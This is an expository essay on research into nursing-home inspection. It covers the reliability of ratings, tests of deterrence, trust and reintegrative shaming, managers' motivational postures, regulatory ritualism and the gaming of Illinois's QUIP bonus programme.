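The Australian coefficient was already 0.93 before the two sides conferred, so discussion cannot explain most of the agreement. Discussion can also produce agreement without accuracy, because a confident inspector may persuade the other. Shared training is a more serious alternative explanation. The nurses and the official teams worked in the same state and profession, and they may have agreed because they had learned the same habits, regardless of how the standards were written. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that their fieldwork points to serious inconsistency between Australian states. In addition, only two nurses provided all the independent ratings, although the results were similar for both.

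The Braithwaites would see shared habits as part of their own explanation. They compare inspectors to police officers, who learn their work mainly from colleagues' stories about difficult cases, and they think that simple standards give inspectors something to tell stories about. But if the shared culture accounts for most of the consistency, a government that copied the 31 standards without it might get very inconsistent ratings. The Braithwaites themselves say that broad standards depend on a degree of trust and community among the people who use them, and that in Australia this lasted only a short time.

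Having more standards also makes inspectors less likely to agree by chance. An Australian inspector who found a problem could record it under 30 wrong standards, compared with 499 for an American inspector. The Braithwaites accept this point but deny that it excuses the American system, because a statistical cause doesn't make a wrong citation any better for the home. They also considered whether American homes were harder to rate because they were larger, and found evidence against this in Australia, where ratings were as consistent for large homes as for small ones.

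However, according to a review of earlier research in *Comparative effectiveness analysis of Medicare dialysis facility survey processes*, more federal guidance improved the consistency of nursing-home oversight. This need not contradict the Braithwaites, who accept that an instruction can improve the rating of the item it covers but object to the effect of accumulated instructions on everything else.

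The greatest weakness of the Australian system was validity. To check that residents controlled their own money, inspectors asked a manager how the home handled residents' accounts, looked at the paperwork and asked residents whether they had any problems. Two inspectors who did this would probably agree, but a full audit might have found that the home was defrauding its residents. American inspectors who followed the medication round often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors because they did not follow the round. Braithwaite and Braithwaite say that the first Australian visit reliably uncovered the problems that a superficial check could reveal. They recommend that Australia adopt the American practice of watching treatments.

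There is some evidence that the ratings were valid. The directors of 410 homes rated their own homes soon after an inspection, and their total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors', though the directors were somewhat more generous. The researchers also examined 889 disagreements between directors and inspectors. Directors complained that a resident had misinformed the team in only 3 per cent of them, which counts against the fear that confused residents would mislead inspectors. But the directors had just been through an inspection, and almost all of them had taken a course on the standards, so their agreement partly reflects how well they had learned what inspectors wanted. It does not show that residents in highly rated homes were healthier or happier. In a doctoral thesis on the Australian programme, Courtney (1995) argued that official rhetoric obscured what life in the homes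 was like and that the promised benefits remained open to question.

### Later evidence on American inspections

Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006) reported an American test with a design close to the Australian one in *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*. Two teams, one from the local region and one from outside it, inspected Kansas homes together. They largely agreed on how many deficiencies a home had, with a coefficient of 0.87 for all deficiencies and 0.76 for those that involved actual harm or worse. But in a substantial number of cases they disagreed about which regulation the home had broken, or about how serious and widespread the problem was.

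The result supports the Braithwaites' description of inspectors who recognise a bad home and then look for a citation number to use. It also weakens their broader claim, because the American 0.87 is not far below the Australian 0.93. American inspectors appear to have been fairly consistent about the overall condition of a home but much less consistent about individual citations. Those citations still matter a great deal to the home because the federal grid ties the penalty to each one's severity and scope.

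Kansas is a single state, and differences between states may be larger. Braithwaite and colleagues cite figures from the early 2000s of 1.8 deficiencies per home in New Mexico and 14.3 in Nevada. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in care, but care in Nevada was probably not eight times worse. *Care Deficiencies and Super-Organization of American Nursing Homes in Hospital Referral Region* attributes much of the variation in deficiencies to the state and the local hospital region, and suggests staffing rules and public payment rates as possible causes. The Center for Medicare Advocacy also describes research in which state inspectors said they sometimes chose not to cite a deficiency because they thought talking to the home was enough.

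The teams themselves vary widely. Skinner and Stevenson (2025), in *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States*, examined federal data for 2023, when 5,334 inspectors covered about 15,000 homes:

| In 2023 | Lowest state | National | Highest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on a regular inspection (average) | 2.0 (Kansas, Wyoming) | 2.9 | 4.6 (Connecticut) |
| Share of inspection work done by registered nurses | 18% (Colorado, South Carolina) | 66% | 94% (Louisiana) |
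| Inspectors with at least four years' experience | 18% (Kentucky) | 45% | 72% (Michigan) |

One home administrator told the Braithwaites' team that nurses mostly find nursing deficiencies. If that is true, homes in Louisiana and Colorado should get rather different reports for the same care. Skinner and Stevenson found little research on whether an inspection team's make-up affects what it cites.

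Despite this inconsistency, American inspection results provide information about care. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes improved in several ways in response to an inspection, but nearly all of these improvements disappeared as soon as it ended. A rating is therefore a poor guide to the care a home provides on an ordinary day. But higher-rated homes were still better than lower-rated ones, and patients who went to them were less likely to die. The Australian researchers had no comparable test of whether their more consistent ratings predicted residents' outcomes.

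Federal inspectors still check the states' work much as they did in Wisconsin. According to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*, they inspect some homes independently within 60 days of the state team's inspection and compare the results. In May 2026 CMS told state agencies that it would do fewer checks on state inspections that fiscal year.

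## How managers responded to inspectors, and the typology that followed (1991–2007)

Because the Australian ratings were consistent, the researchers could use them to study why some homes complied with the standards better than others. They compared the ratings with what the 410 directors of nursing had told them in interviews, and later with ratings from a second inspection. They first found little support for the assumption, held by many economists and lawyers, that managers comply when they expect penalties to cost more than compliance does. They had more success explaining compliance when they studied how inspectors treated managers. They also classified managers' motivational postures.

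### Fear of penalties

Nursing homes were a good place to look for deterrence, as Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) explain in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*. In a large company, the executives who worry about a penalty may have little control over the staff who break the rules. An Australian nursing home had about 40 employees and usually no middle managers, and 76 per cent of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions. A director who feared a penalty could therefore act to prevent violations.

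For each sanction, the researchers multiplied three of the director's beliefs, and then they added up the results:

expected cost of non-compliance = sum, over all sanctions, of (chance of detection × chance of the sanction after detection × severity of the sanction)

Interviewers asked directors to imagine a home that continually failed six standards. Directors estimated the chance that the government would find out and the chance of each sanction if the home had still not fixed the failings a year later. They also rated the severity of the sanctions on a scale where a stop on federal payments for new residents counted as 1. On average, directors put the chance of federal detection at 0.76, the chance of then losing all federal funding at 0.42, and the severity of that loss at 8.5. For a director with exactly these views, the expected severity of that sanction would be 0.76 × 0.42 × 8.5,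 or about 2.7. The researchers thought the directors' probability estimates were unrealistically high.

These expected costs had almost no relationship with how well the homes complied:

| Sanction | Median severity | Correlation between expected cost and inspectors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on federal payments for new residents | 1 (fixed) | −0.03 |
| Loss of the annual increase in federal funding | 2 | −0.07 |
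| Loss of all federal funding | 5 | −0.01 |
| State prosecution and a $2,000 fine | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Loss of the state licence | 8 | 0.02 |
| All five together | | −0.01 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that compliance rose in step with the expected cost, and 0 would mean no relationship. The results were equally weak for the directors' own ratings of their homes and for models that controlled for each home's ownership, size, age, residents and location.

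Homes did comply slightly better when their directors thought that the state government would probably detect failings. Even in the largest estimate, though, a difference of one standard deviation in this belief went with only about two-thirds of a point on a compliance scale from 0 to 31. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put all the sanctions into one model. Location mattered far more, and homes in South Australia complied much less than homes in the other states.

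The researchers tried eight ways to find support for the theory. They asked about a single failing that lasted a month instead of six continual ones, and they analysed each state separately. They looked for an effect among directors who had thought about the legal consequences, directors who were less emotional, and directors who did not much believe in the standards. They allowed for the possibility that extra risk makes no difference once a threat is frightening. They also looked separately at the 64 directors who owned all or part of their nursing homes, but even the prospect of a year in prison for the owner had no significant effect on them. Finally, they sorted the standards by how much they cost to meet. None of the eight revealed a consistent effect of expected penalties.

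This does not show that penalties are useless. Directors all worked under the same federal sanctions and most thought detection likely, so the study could compare more worried directors with less worried ones but could not show what would have happened without sanctions. Some directors also told the interviewers that they were only guessing, which makes any real relationship harder to find. Braithwaite and Makkai suspected that threats did matter to some managers in some situations, an effect that an average across 410 homes would hide.

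In *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) repeated the test with data collected over time and again found that expected penalties did not explain compliance overall. According to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), US federal regulators imposed $204 million in fines on nursing homes in 2023, but researchers still know little about whether such fines deter homes from breaking the rules.

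### Trust, fairness and disapproval

Inspectors returned to 341 of the 410 homes for a second inspection, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first. The researchers could then compare homes that had started with similar ratings and see which had improved.

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) report that compliance improved where directors felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. This creates a dilemma, because inspectors have the least reason to trust the homes that most need to improve. Inspectors treated homes at risk of slipping into poor care with more distrust and intervened in them more. Some of the association may therefore run the other way, with inspectors trusting homes that were already likely to do well. Braithwaite and Makkai suggest that inspectors should respond to what each home does instead of using the same strategy for all of them.

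The group also tested whether fair treatment improved compliance. Psychologists who study procedural justice argue that people are more likely to obey the law when they think officials have treated them fairly, even if the decision goes against them. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, measured six aspects of fairness, including consistency, impartiality and respect for the director's rights. They sent questionnaires to the 238 directors still in charge of the same home at the second inspection, and 83 per cent replied.

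The director's sense of having had some control over the process was the only aspect of fairness that predicted improvement. In the survey, 71 per cent of directors agreed that inspectors had taken notice of what they said, and 49 per cent that it had influenced the final ratings. This fits the Australian practice of discussing ratings with the home before settling them. However, directors answered these questions after the second inspection, when they already knew how the home had done, so those whose ratings had just gone up may have been more inclined to remember the inspectors as good listeners.

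In the same paper, the head of a state nursing-home association in the United States warned the researchers that a home that resented an unfair fine would take the money out of food or medical supplies rather than profits. The manager would then blame the regulators for what happened to the residents.

The researchers also studied how inspectors expressed disapproval. John Braithwaite had argued in 1989 that disapproval reduces wrongdoing when it condemns the act but leaves the person a way back to good standing, which he called reintegrative shaming. Stigmatising shaming treats the person as bad and is likely to make things worse. Braithwaite and colleagues describe how skilled American inspectors used the reintegrative approach with a kitchen manager who had failed the dietary standards. The inspectors looked the manager in the eye as they announced the result, then said nothing. The manager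 filled the silence by accepting responsibility and promising to fix the problems, and the inspectors nodded respectfully, as if they had expected this.

In 1994 Makkai and Braithwaite published a test of this theory, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*. They divided Australian inspection teams into three groups according to their attitudes to homes that broke the rules:

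| Team's attitude to a failing home | Change in compliance after the inspection |
|---|---|
| Reintegrative: disapproves of the failing without writing off the manager | Improved significantly |
| Tolerant and understanding | Fell between the other two |
| Stigmatising | Dropped by about as much as it improved under reintegrative teams |

Tolerant teams (middle row) did worse than reintegrative ones, even though both were friendly. This suggests that homes improve more when inspectors also make it clear that a failing is unacceptable.

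These findings call for some caution because the researchers grouped teams by their inspectors' beliefs about enforcement, which may differ from how inspectors behaved in homes. Inspectors also produced the compliance ratings, so stigmatising teams might have marked homes more harshly. Inspectors and independent nurses agreed closely, which counts against this explanation, but nurses checked the ratings in only 50 homes. Later research on individuals also complicated the theory. Harris (2006), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, interviewed 720 people whom police had caught driving over the alcohol limit. Their perception of others' disapproval predicted how much shame they felt, but the relationship was more complex than Harris had expected from the theory.

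Other results from the project are consistent with this. Braithwaite and colleagues report that homes improved more after visits from teams that used a lot of praise, even after allowing for other factors. All-female teams also had better results. But the researchers tested all these explanations on the same homes, and anyone who tests many explanations on one set of data will find some that appear to succeed by chance. The findings on trust, praise and shaming are therefore not independent confirmations of one another.

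### Four postures

The group's early papers measured managers' attitudes with a simple scale of belief, based on each director's 62 ratings of how desirable and practical the standards were. Directors who believed in the standards got slightly better ratings from inspectors, but did not rate their own homes any higher. Makkai and Braithwaite (1991), in *Criminological Theories and Regulatory Compliance*, tested four theories of crime on the same homes and found partial support for each. One significant influence was a lack of legitimate opportunities to succeed, the cause of crime that Merton had emphasised.

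A scale from belief to disbelief leaves out many differences in managers' attitudes. One director might approve of every standard but think the inspectors had no business enforcing them, while another might have no opinion because they had stopped paying attention. To describe such differences, Valerie Braithwaite and others in the group began with a typology by the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who divided businesses that break the law into three types. Amoral calculators break it when it pays, so regulators should threaten them. Political citizens break it because they disagree with it on principle, so regulators should negotiate and try to persuade them. Incompetent organisations break it because they are badly run, so regulators should give them advice.

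Australian nursing-home regulators did not think about homes this way, so the typology was a poor fit. The group published its own alternative in *Regulatory Styles, Motivational Postures and Nursing Home Compliance* (1994). Valerie Braithwaite defines a motivational posture as a set of beliefs and attitudes that sums up how people feel about a regulator and how much distance they want to keep from it.

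She identified the postures by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. The 1991 deterrence paper provides a simple example of the method. The researchers asked seven questions about how much control a director had over the home. Directors who said they could run the home as they liked also tended to say that they had the final say on important decisions. But these answers were only weakly related to questions about the owner's involvement in budgets and management. The researchers concluded that the seven questions measured two different things, authority over staff and independence from the owner. Valerie Braithwaite applied the same method to directors' attitudes towards the regulator and found four postures:

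- **Managerial accommodation**, in which the director accepts the regulator's mission and manages the home accordingly.
- **Capture**, in which the director gives in to whatever the regulator wants. The term usually describes an industry that controls its regulator, but here the regulator has captured the manager.
- **Resistance**, in which the director openly opposes the regulator's power or how it uses that power.
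- **Disengagement**, in which the director has withdrawn so far that the regulator has little influence.

Compliance was lowest among directors who resisted or had disengaged. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, resisters, unlike disengaged directors, often became compliant over time. They argued with inspectors and complained to their superiors, and sometimes they won. Once they saw that inspectors would listen and admit mistakes, they were more willing to give way on other matters. Resisters were less likely to change if they saw the regulator as coercive.

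Disengaged directors seldom changed in this way. In the small Australian and English homes of the 1980s, the researchers met matrons who were alcoholic or depressed. One director in New South Wales said backward homes stayed away from professional meetings so that their peers would not find out how far behind they were. Disengaged matrons usually lost their jobs eventually, through some combination of pressure from regulators, worried owners and staff tired of covering for them. An American administrator could hardly disengage at all, because failing to submit a plan of correction on time would almost certainly lead to dismissal.

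### Taxpayers and a fifth posture

Valerie Braithwaite later surveyed both ordinary and more sophisticated Australian taxpayers about how they regarded the tax office. From this work she added a fifth posture, game-playing, in which people study the rules closely to find ways of escaping their purpose. She also renamed two of the original postures, changing managerial accommodation to commitment and capture to capitulation.

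The 2007 book compares the five postures using an analogy in which a regulator tells nursing homes to jump over a bar. Committed managers jump as high as they can, and capitulators just clear the bar. Resisters say the regulator has no right to ask and has put the bar in the wrong place. Disengaged managers wonder what the regulator will think of next and ask for a drink. Game-players produce legal advice that the bar is lower than it looks, and plan to change the home's licence before the rule takes effect.

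The later research also showed that managers with different postures react differently to the same treatment. Resistant people complied better afterwards if they thought the regulator had treated them fairly and trusted them. Fairness and trust had no such effect on people who had dismissed the regulator's authority altogether, the attitude Valerie Braithwaite associates with disengagement and game-playing. These people were also less likely to see the regulator as powerful, but those who did were more likely to comply. The average effects of trust and fairness in the nursing-home surveys may therefore combine a benefit for some managers with no benefit for others.

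Research on Australian taxpayers also supports the emphasis on trust. For *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, Murphy surveyed 2,292 people whom the tax office had accused of avoiding tax. She found that threats and legal coercion could fail to secure compliance and argued that regulators also needed to consider trust. Her respondents were already in dispute with the tax office, so they may have been more sensitive than most taxpayers or nursing-home managers to how a regulator treated them.

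### How the postures fit Merton's scheme

The postures began as patterns in survey answers, whereas Merton built his categories from a distinction between goals and means. John Braithwaite had already applied a similar distinction to regulation in *Improving Regulatory Compliance* (1993), where he argued that believing in a law can mean believing in its rules, its objectives, or both. A truck driver who takes all the rest breaks the law requires may still think it safe to drive after an all-night party. This driver is dangerous because he accepts the rule but rejects its objective. A business that accepts the objective but rejects the rule may find a better way to achieve the objective.

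The 2007 book then connects the postures to Merton's scheme. It likens commitment to conformity, resistance to rebellion, and disengagement to retreatism, and it treats capitulation and game-playing as forms of ritualism. It calls capitulation "the heartland of ritualism in nursing home regulation" and game-playing its cutting edge. Combining the two schemes gives roughly this result:

| Response | Regulator's goals | Regulator's means | Example in a nursing home |
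|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (conformity, and some innovation) | Accepts | Accepts, or finds something better | A director pays for services for residents out of her own pocket when the owner will not |
| Capitulation (ritualism) | Has no interest beyond what the rules demand | Accepts | A manager fixes whatever the inspectors list and lets standards slip until they return |
| Game-playing (ritualism) | Rejects | Exploits | A nurse records residents' conditions in whichever way brings in more money or attracts less scrutiny |
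| Resistance (rebellion) | Disputes, or may share | Rejects | A manager challenges the inspectors at the exit conference and complains to their superiors |
| Disengagement (retreatism) | Has given up on them | Has given up on them | A depressed matron ignores the inspectors and avoids other managers |

Disengagement fits retreatism well, but resistance is a poor fit for rebellion because Merton's rebel wants to replace the existing goals as well as the means. The resister in the story about the bar says the regulator should set the bar where it would benefit residents. This manager shares the regulator's goal and objects only to the means, which is closer to Merton's innovator.

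Game-playing also differs somewhat from ritualism in Merton's sense. Merton's ritualists obey the rules faithfully because they have forgotten what the rules are for, while game-players know the purpose and want to avoid it. Braithwaite and colleagues group the two together because in both cases the home follows the letter of the rules without achieving their purpose. But the two call for different responses. A regulator might remind a ritualist of the purpose of a care plan, while a game-player already understands it and needs a rule that is harder to exploit.

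Ritualism comes from Merton's typology, while resistance and commitment come from a separate one drawn from Valerie Braithwaite's surveys. The three are sometimes listed together as if they were the only responses to regulation. That list leaves out disengagement, which was associated with some of the worst compliance in the surveys, and obscures the difference between capitulation and game-playing.

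The legal scholars Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking applied the idea of ritualism outside business regulation, to the Universal Periodic Review, in which members of the United Nations examine each other's human-rights records. A government can take part and accept recommendations without doing much to protect anyone's rights. Like a nursing home, a government may find it easier to follow the procedure than to refuse to take part.

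### How well the classification works

People can change postures, and the nursing-home researchers saw resisters become compliant. The research on taxpayers found that people can also hold several postures at once. During a dispute over tax schemes, all five postures became stronger among the taxpayers involved. Braithwaite and colleagues explain this with the hypothetical example of a nurse under police investigation for abusing a resident. She may become more conscious of her commitment to gentle care, resent the way the police question her and look for ways to make the records favour her. She may also think about leaving the profession, and she may quickly accept a deal if the police offer one. If she were surveyed that week, she might score high on every posture.

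A whole home is hard to classify because its staff may respond to regulation in different ways. A director may be committed to good care while a specialist nurse manipulates the resident assessments and exhausted aides no longer care about the regulator's aims. Braithwaite and colleagues suggest that disengagement may be the dominant response among American nurse aides, although it is rare among their managers. Aides provide most of the care, but the postures were derived from Australian surveys of directors. A director's score therefore shows how the home deals with its regulator but may reveal little about how aides treat residents.

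The typology also does not account well for homes that want to comply but cannot. Kagan and Scholz included incompetent organisations, but the later typology left that category out. A home with too few staff or a confused manager may accept both the goals and the procedures, and so count as committed, while its residents get poor care. Competence and confidence seem to affect compliance. According to an article published by IIRP, an institute for restorative practices, Ann Jenkins found in the same nursing-home data that managers who felt confident that they could comply did so better in later inspections. John Braithwaite's 1993 paper lists six causes of non-compliance, including high costs and a failure to understand the law, and motivational postures cover only some of them.

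The surveys measured capture, which the group later renamed capitulation and interpreted as ritualistic, but they did not measure ritualism itself. A manager who gives in to the regulator may still run a home where residents do well, especially if the regulator asks for sensible things. Whether a home is ritualistic depends on whether it still pursues its aims, as well as on the manager's attitude to inspectors. Game-playing emerged as a separate posture in the tax research, so claims about its role in nursing homes also rest on observation, as does the researchers' view that capitulation was the usual posture of American managers.

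Inspectors' ratings are also difficult to use for studying ritualism, because a home that has learned to satisfy inspectors without improving its care will have a high compliance score. The statistical results on trust and shaming could therefore include some homes that had only become better at passing inspections. Australian inspectors reduced this risk by talking with residents, but this helped less on matters such as residents' money, where inspectors relied on paperwork.

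An inspector may be unable to tell capitulation from commitment in a single visit, because both kinds of manager will have fixed the problems in the last report and will promise to fix the next ones. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the difference appears over time because the committed manager keeps improving after meeting the standard and the capitulator stops. They describe the result as "roller-coaster or yo-yo compliance". Chen and Dillender's finding that most improvements in American homes disappeared after an inspection fits this description, but it does not prove that the managers had lost interest in good care. Some homes may have paid for extra staff during the inspection that they could not afford all year.

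Inspectors who recognise capitulation may have a good reason not to mention it. Braithwaite and colleagues observed that sophisticated inspectors would speak to a capitulating or game-playing manager as though the manager were committed, to encourage commitment. The manager may then begin to live up to the description, but otherwise the inspector has praised a commitment that neither of them believes in.

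## The rituals of staff and inspectors, and the proposed remedies (2007)

Motivational postures describe people's attitudes to a regulator. *Regulating Aged Care* also classifies the rituals that people with those attitudes perform, and it covers inspectors, politicians and scientists as well as care staff. Braithwaite and colleagues say they did not begin with the idea that ritualism was the main response to regulation, but came to it through their fieldwork. They name ten kinds:

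| Kind of ritualism | What people do |
|---|---|
| Rule | Write a rule instead of solving the problem |
| Objectivity | Use an objective measure where a subjective one would do more for care |
| Documentation | Get the documents right and the care wrong |
| Protocol | Follow a set procedure even when it makes outcomes worse |
| Random sampling | Pick residents at random and pass over problems already in view |
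| Scientific | Inspect badly while pretending to do good science |
| Legal | Follow the letter of the law and not its spirit |
| Technological | Fix on a technology that misses the problem |
| Participatory | Hold meetings that claim to give people a say but alienate them or send them to sleep |
| Market | Persist with free markets even when they reduce welfare |

These kinds overlap, and many of the book's examples fit two or three of them. The researchers illustrate each kind but do not count how often it occurs.

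### Records of care that nobody gave

The evidence is best for documentation ritualism, because researchers can compare a record with the care a resident received. The false turning charts were one example. Braithwaite and colleagues also describe a study by John Schnelle and others of 779 residents in 30 American homes. Staff tended to document an assessment and a plan for regular help getting to the toilet for incontinent residents. But among residents who could report accurately on their care, those with a toileting schedule in their records said they got no more help than those without one.

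Residents who got help getting to the toilet three or four times a day were more than twice as likely to be able to stand unaided as those who got none. Braithwaite and colleagues take this to mean that staff helped the people who were easiest to help. Schnelle's team suggested, more charitably, that staff had used the wrong criteria to decide who should be on a schedule. It is also possible that regular trips to the toilet help people stay able to stand.

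The records of restraints, which staff were supposed to untie every two hours, were also unreliable. Joseph Ouslander had researchers put an invisible fluorescent mark on the knots that showed, under a special light, whether anyone had untied them. In most cases staff had recorded a release that never happened. Inspectors had used a cruder version of this test in the 1980s, marking the knots with a felt pen. The researchers remember one old woman who covered the mark with her hand when she realised that the inspector had put it there to help her.

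Many homes also kept sheets recording how much of each meal a resident ate. A Chicago inspector described a food supervisor who could not understand why so much food came back on the trays when the sheets showed everyone was eating well. Nobody could use the sheets to find the residents who were going hungry. Braithwaite and colleagues' evidence better supports the claim that false records hide malnutrition than their stronger claim that such rituals cause it.

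Even an accurate care plan could be useless. At another Chicago home, the aides who washed and fed the residents had no access to the care plans. A nurse said the home had them to show the state's inspectors. The inspectors later explained that many homes kept documents away from aides in case the aides wrote something that would get the home into trouble. In 1988, a home in New South Wales wrote care plans for 105 residents between a state inspection on a Friday and a federal one it expected on the Monday.

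*The social dynamics of elder care* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion from 40 ethnographies, biographies and autobiographies about nursing homes. It argues that staff learn to neglect residents as an unintended effect of daily rituals of rules, documentation and efficiency. But people who write books about nursing homes may have had unusually bad experiences in them, so these sources cannot show how common such neglect is.

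### Rules and protocols

Rule ritualism usually begins outside the nursing home. A newspaper exposes medication errors, a consumer group demands action, and the government requires homes to keep more records of medication. The new rule costs the government almost nothing, and the politician, the campaigners and the journalist can all point to it as a result. But inspectors seldom get extra time to check it, so they spend a little less time on every other rule, including those the same campaigners won a year earlier.

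Homes do this too. When an inspector in Texas remarked that a home must have a policy on theft, a resident replied that its policy was to report thefts to the police, after which nothing happened and the home blamed the police. In Indiana, an inspector pointed out that a kitchen hand had left food uncovered, and the owner fired the worker on the spot. The inspector said the firing would not affect the report.

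Protocols, which set out exactly how to assess something, cause problems even when they measure accurately. The largest American example was the Minimum Data Set, the national resident assessment. Inspectors used it to find homes whose results were worse than those of three-quarters of homes in the state, but many homes were too small for this comparison to be reliable. If 5 per cent of a home's residents would typically develop a pressure sore over three months, the rate in a home with 100 residents could easily fall between 1 and 11 per cent by chance. In a small home, one or two residents who arrived with sores could turn a good result into a bad one.

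Completing the assessment also took so long that homes gave the job to specialist nurses. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that this took some of the most capable nurses away from residents. It also favoured large homes, although small ones found it easier to create a homelike atmosphere. Before adding a protocol, they would therefore ask what other checks it would displace, how much nursing time it would take, how often staff would fake it and what it would cost to catch them.

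### Meetings where residents said nothing

Regulators also required participation. Many American states made homes invite residents and their relatives to a care-planning meeting every three months, and Australian inspectors pressed homes to set up residents' committees. Homes held the meetings, but at most of the care-planning meetings the researchers watched, the professionals used medical language and the resident said nothing. Staff often coached the president of a residents' council to keep the discussion to outings and activities. Residents who complained about the food or the care were usually told to take it up with a manager.

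Valerie Braithwaite attended a residents' committee meeting in an Australian country town in 1988. After two minor items, nobody had anything else to raise. The president told her, "Someone from the government says we have to have them", and asked whether she was running the meeting properly. Braithwaite suggested planning some social events, and the president asked whether to record that Mrs Braithwaite had suggested this. The residents then had a lively conversation about Christmas shopping.

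The spread of residents' committees in Australia is weak evidence that residents gained any power. The researchers found no significant effect of resident participation in their Australian data, but more than 90 per cent of homes had a committee by then, so there were few without one for comparison. Committees had other benefits. When Australian homes surveyed residents who attended, those who enjoyed the meetings typically outnumbered those who disliked them by five or ten to one, and some American residents valued the meetings simply as something to do.

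Some meetings did change decisions. The anthropologist Renee Rose Shield recorded one about an 89-year-old woman with a cataract. Before the woman came in, her son told the staff that she would never want surgery and still expected to go home, and that he did not dare discuss this with her. The doctor reminded him that the decision was hers. When the doctor asked her directly, she said she had already given notice on her apartment and might well have the operation if her own physician recommended it. Braithwaite and colleagues found that meetings worked when someone translated for the resident in this way, usually a relative or an ombudsman (an official who takes up residents' complaints).

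### What inspectors did

Inspectors answered to the federal government, which wanted completed forms, a properly drawn sample of residents and a plan of correction for each deficiency. They responded much as nursing-home staff did, by guessing at answers and bending the procedures. One inspector explained that when they had to pick every fifth name on a list, they could number the residents 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 to get the person they wanted.

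Following the procedure could keep inspectors from noticing problems or following them up. An Oklahoma dietary inspector complained to the researchers that she was too busy with forms and sample cases to follow up a problem she had noticed. As she spoke, a colleague was working out which residents were in his sample and had not noticed a group of people asleep in the dining room with their meals untouched.

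Inspectors also let rituals pass when they recognised them. In a southern American state, the rules required a home's infection control committee to meet every three months. Inspectors discovered that the director of nursing had invented the minutes of one meeting when they saw that the minutes discussed the condition of a resident who had been dead for months. The director cried, and the team leader assured her before the exit conference that the report would not be harsh. At the conference, a nurse on the inspection team said she had not seen satisfactory records, then waited in silence for the director to take responsibility. The team leader broke the silence by telling the director to keep an eye on the bath temperature.

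The most common ritual involved both homes and regulators. American homes accepted more than 90 per cent of deficiencies without argument, even when they disagreed, as long as no sanction followed. The manager then wrote a plan of correction that promised a new policy, a training session or the dismissal of someone the home had already meant to dismiss. This gave regulators a plan to file and let the manager get rid of the inspectors, but the problem came back because neither had dealt with its cause.

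Managers who see plans like this succeed have little reason to write better ones. When a home's paperwork is in order, inspectors must do extra work to establish that anything is wrong. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a circle in which ritualistic enforcement produces game-playing and disengagement, which lead to ritualistic compliance. They often saw both halves of this circle but did not test whether homes with more ritualistic inspectors became more ritualistic themselves.

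### Why checking drifts towards paperwork

The researchers take part of their explanation from Michael Power, a British accounting scholar. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that modern societies invest too heavily in "shallow rituals of verification" and neglect other ways of learning how an organisation is doing. These checks comfort people by giving them evidence that someone has things under control.

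Braithwaite and colleagues apply this to a government minister after a scandal. Inspectors who use their judgement may do a lot of good, but the minister has no simple way to prove it to voters. A new reporting requirement is easy to announce. Large scandals are rare, so the minister will probably have changed jobs before anyone finds out whether the requirement works.

The demand for proof then passes down from the minister to the head of the agency, the inspectors and the home's administrator, who asks the nurses for documents. The nurses ask the aides. Each person needs something to show the person above, and a document is easier to pass upwards than an impression of how residents are living. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, but an aide who has no time to do the work can still fill in the form.

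### The Illinois Quality Incentive Program

The Illinois Quality Incentive Program (QUIP), which began in 1985, tried to improve care by paying nursing homes a bonus for each of six quality standards they met, on top of the normal daily Medicaid payment for each resident. A home that met all six became a six-star home. In 1986 Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and the Ford Foundation gave QUIP their top award for innovation in government.

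The bonus programme was a success by the usual measures. Geron (1991) studied 809 participating homes and found that more than 90 per cent of eligible homes joined each year. The homes also got better at earning bonuses, and 27 per cent qualified for five or six by 1988. But Geron could not firmly establish that the standards measured quality, so the rise could reflect better care or more practice at qualifying.

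Braithwaite and colleagues watched how homes qualified for the bonus. One standard called for a homelike environment, so that residents could make their rooms their own with furniture, pictures or perhaps a pet. Inspectors needed evidence they could defend if a home went to court over its bonus, and pictures on the wall were easy to count. Before inspections, managers had staff put up many pictures of film stars, often torn from the same magazine. Some homes hired pot plants and returned them afterwards. The inspections were supposed to be a surprise, but the researchers found that managers who gamed the system usually knew when to expect one.

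Staff also wheeled sleeping residents into activities, because one bonus depended on attendance. Another criterion required homes to meet a certain number of care-planning goals every three months, and managers reprimanded staff who set goals that residents might not reach. One successful goal was that a resident "Will not use profanity at least one time a week", which staff would meet by explaining that swearing was not nice. Another resident's goal was to go to Bible study once a week, which the resident usually did anyway.

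In the practice the researchers considered worst, the bonus led managers to delay help that staff were ready to give. When staff proposed a new goal for a resident, managers sometimes replied that the home had already met its target for the quarter and would start on this one in a month or two.

Illinois regulators knew that homes were gaming the programme, but they expected that if they withheld bonuses, they would face political criticism for writing poor rules and the courts would overrule them. Some inspectors rather admired the homes' ingenuity. Braithwaite and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary market, where a customer who feels cheated can go elsewhere. A regulator cannot simply stop dealing with a nursing home, because someone has to pay for the residents' care. Once a home has outwitted its one regulator, it doesn't have to keep satisfying many customers as a shop does.

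The programme had some good effects. Staff at six-star homes told the researchers they were proud of the rating. But critics objected that the money went to the best homes instead of those with the greatest problems. From July 1991 the state tied payments to what each home was already due, and from February 1992 it cut them to 51.7 per cent of their previous level, according to the Illinois Administrative Code's *Quality Incentive Program (QUIP) Payment Levels*. QUIP ended that year, and the other states with similar programmes, perhaps 15 in all, also gave them up in the 1990s.

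QUIP does not show that payment for quality always fails. In an experiment in San Diego, researchers sorted 36 nursing homes into pairs and offered incentive payments to one home in each pair, chosen at random. Fewer residents died or went to hospital in the homes with incentives. Braithwaite and colleagues object that those homes received more money overall, which could have paid for more staff.

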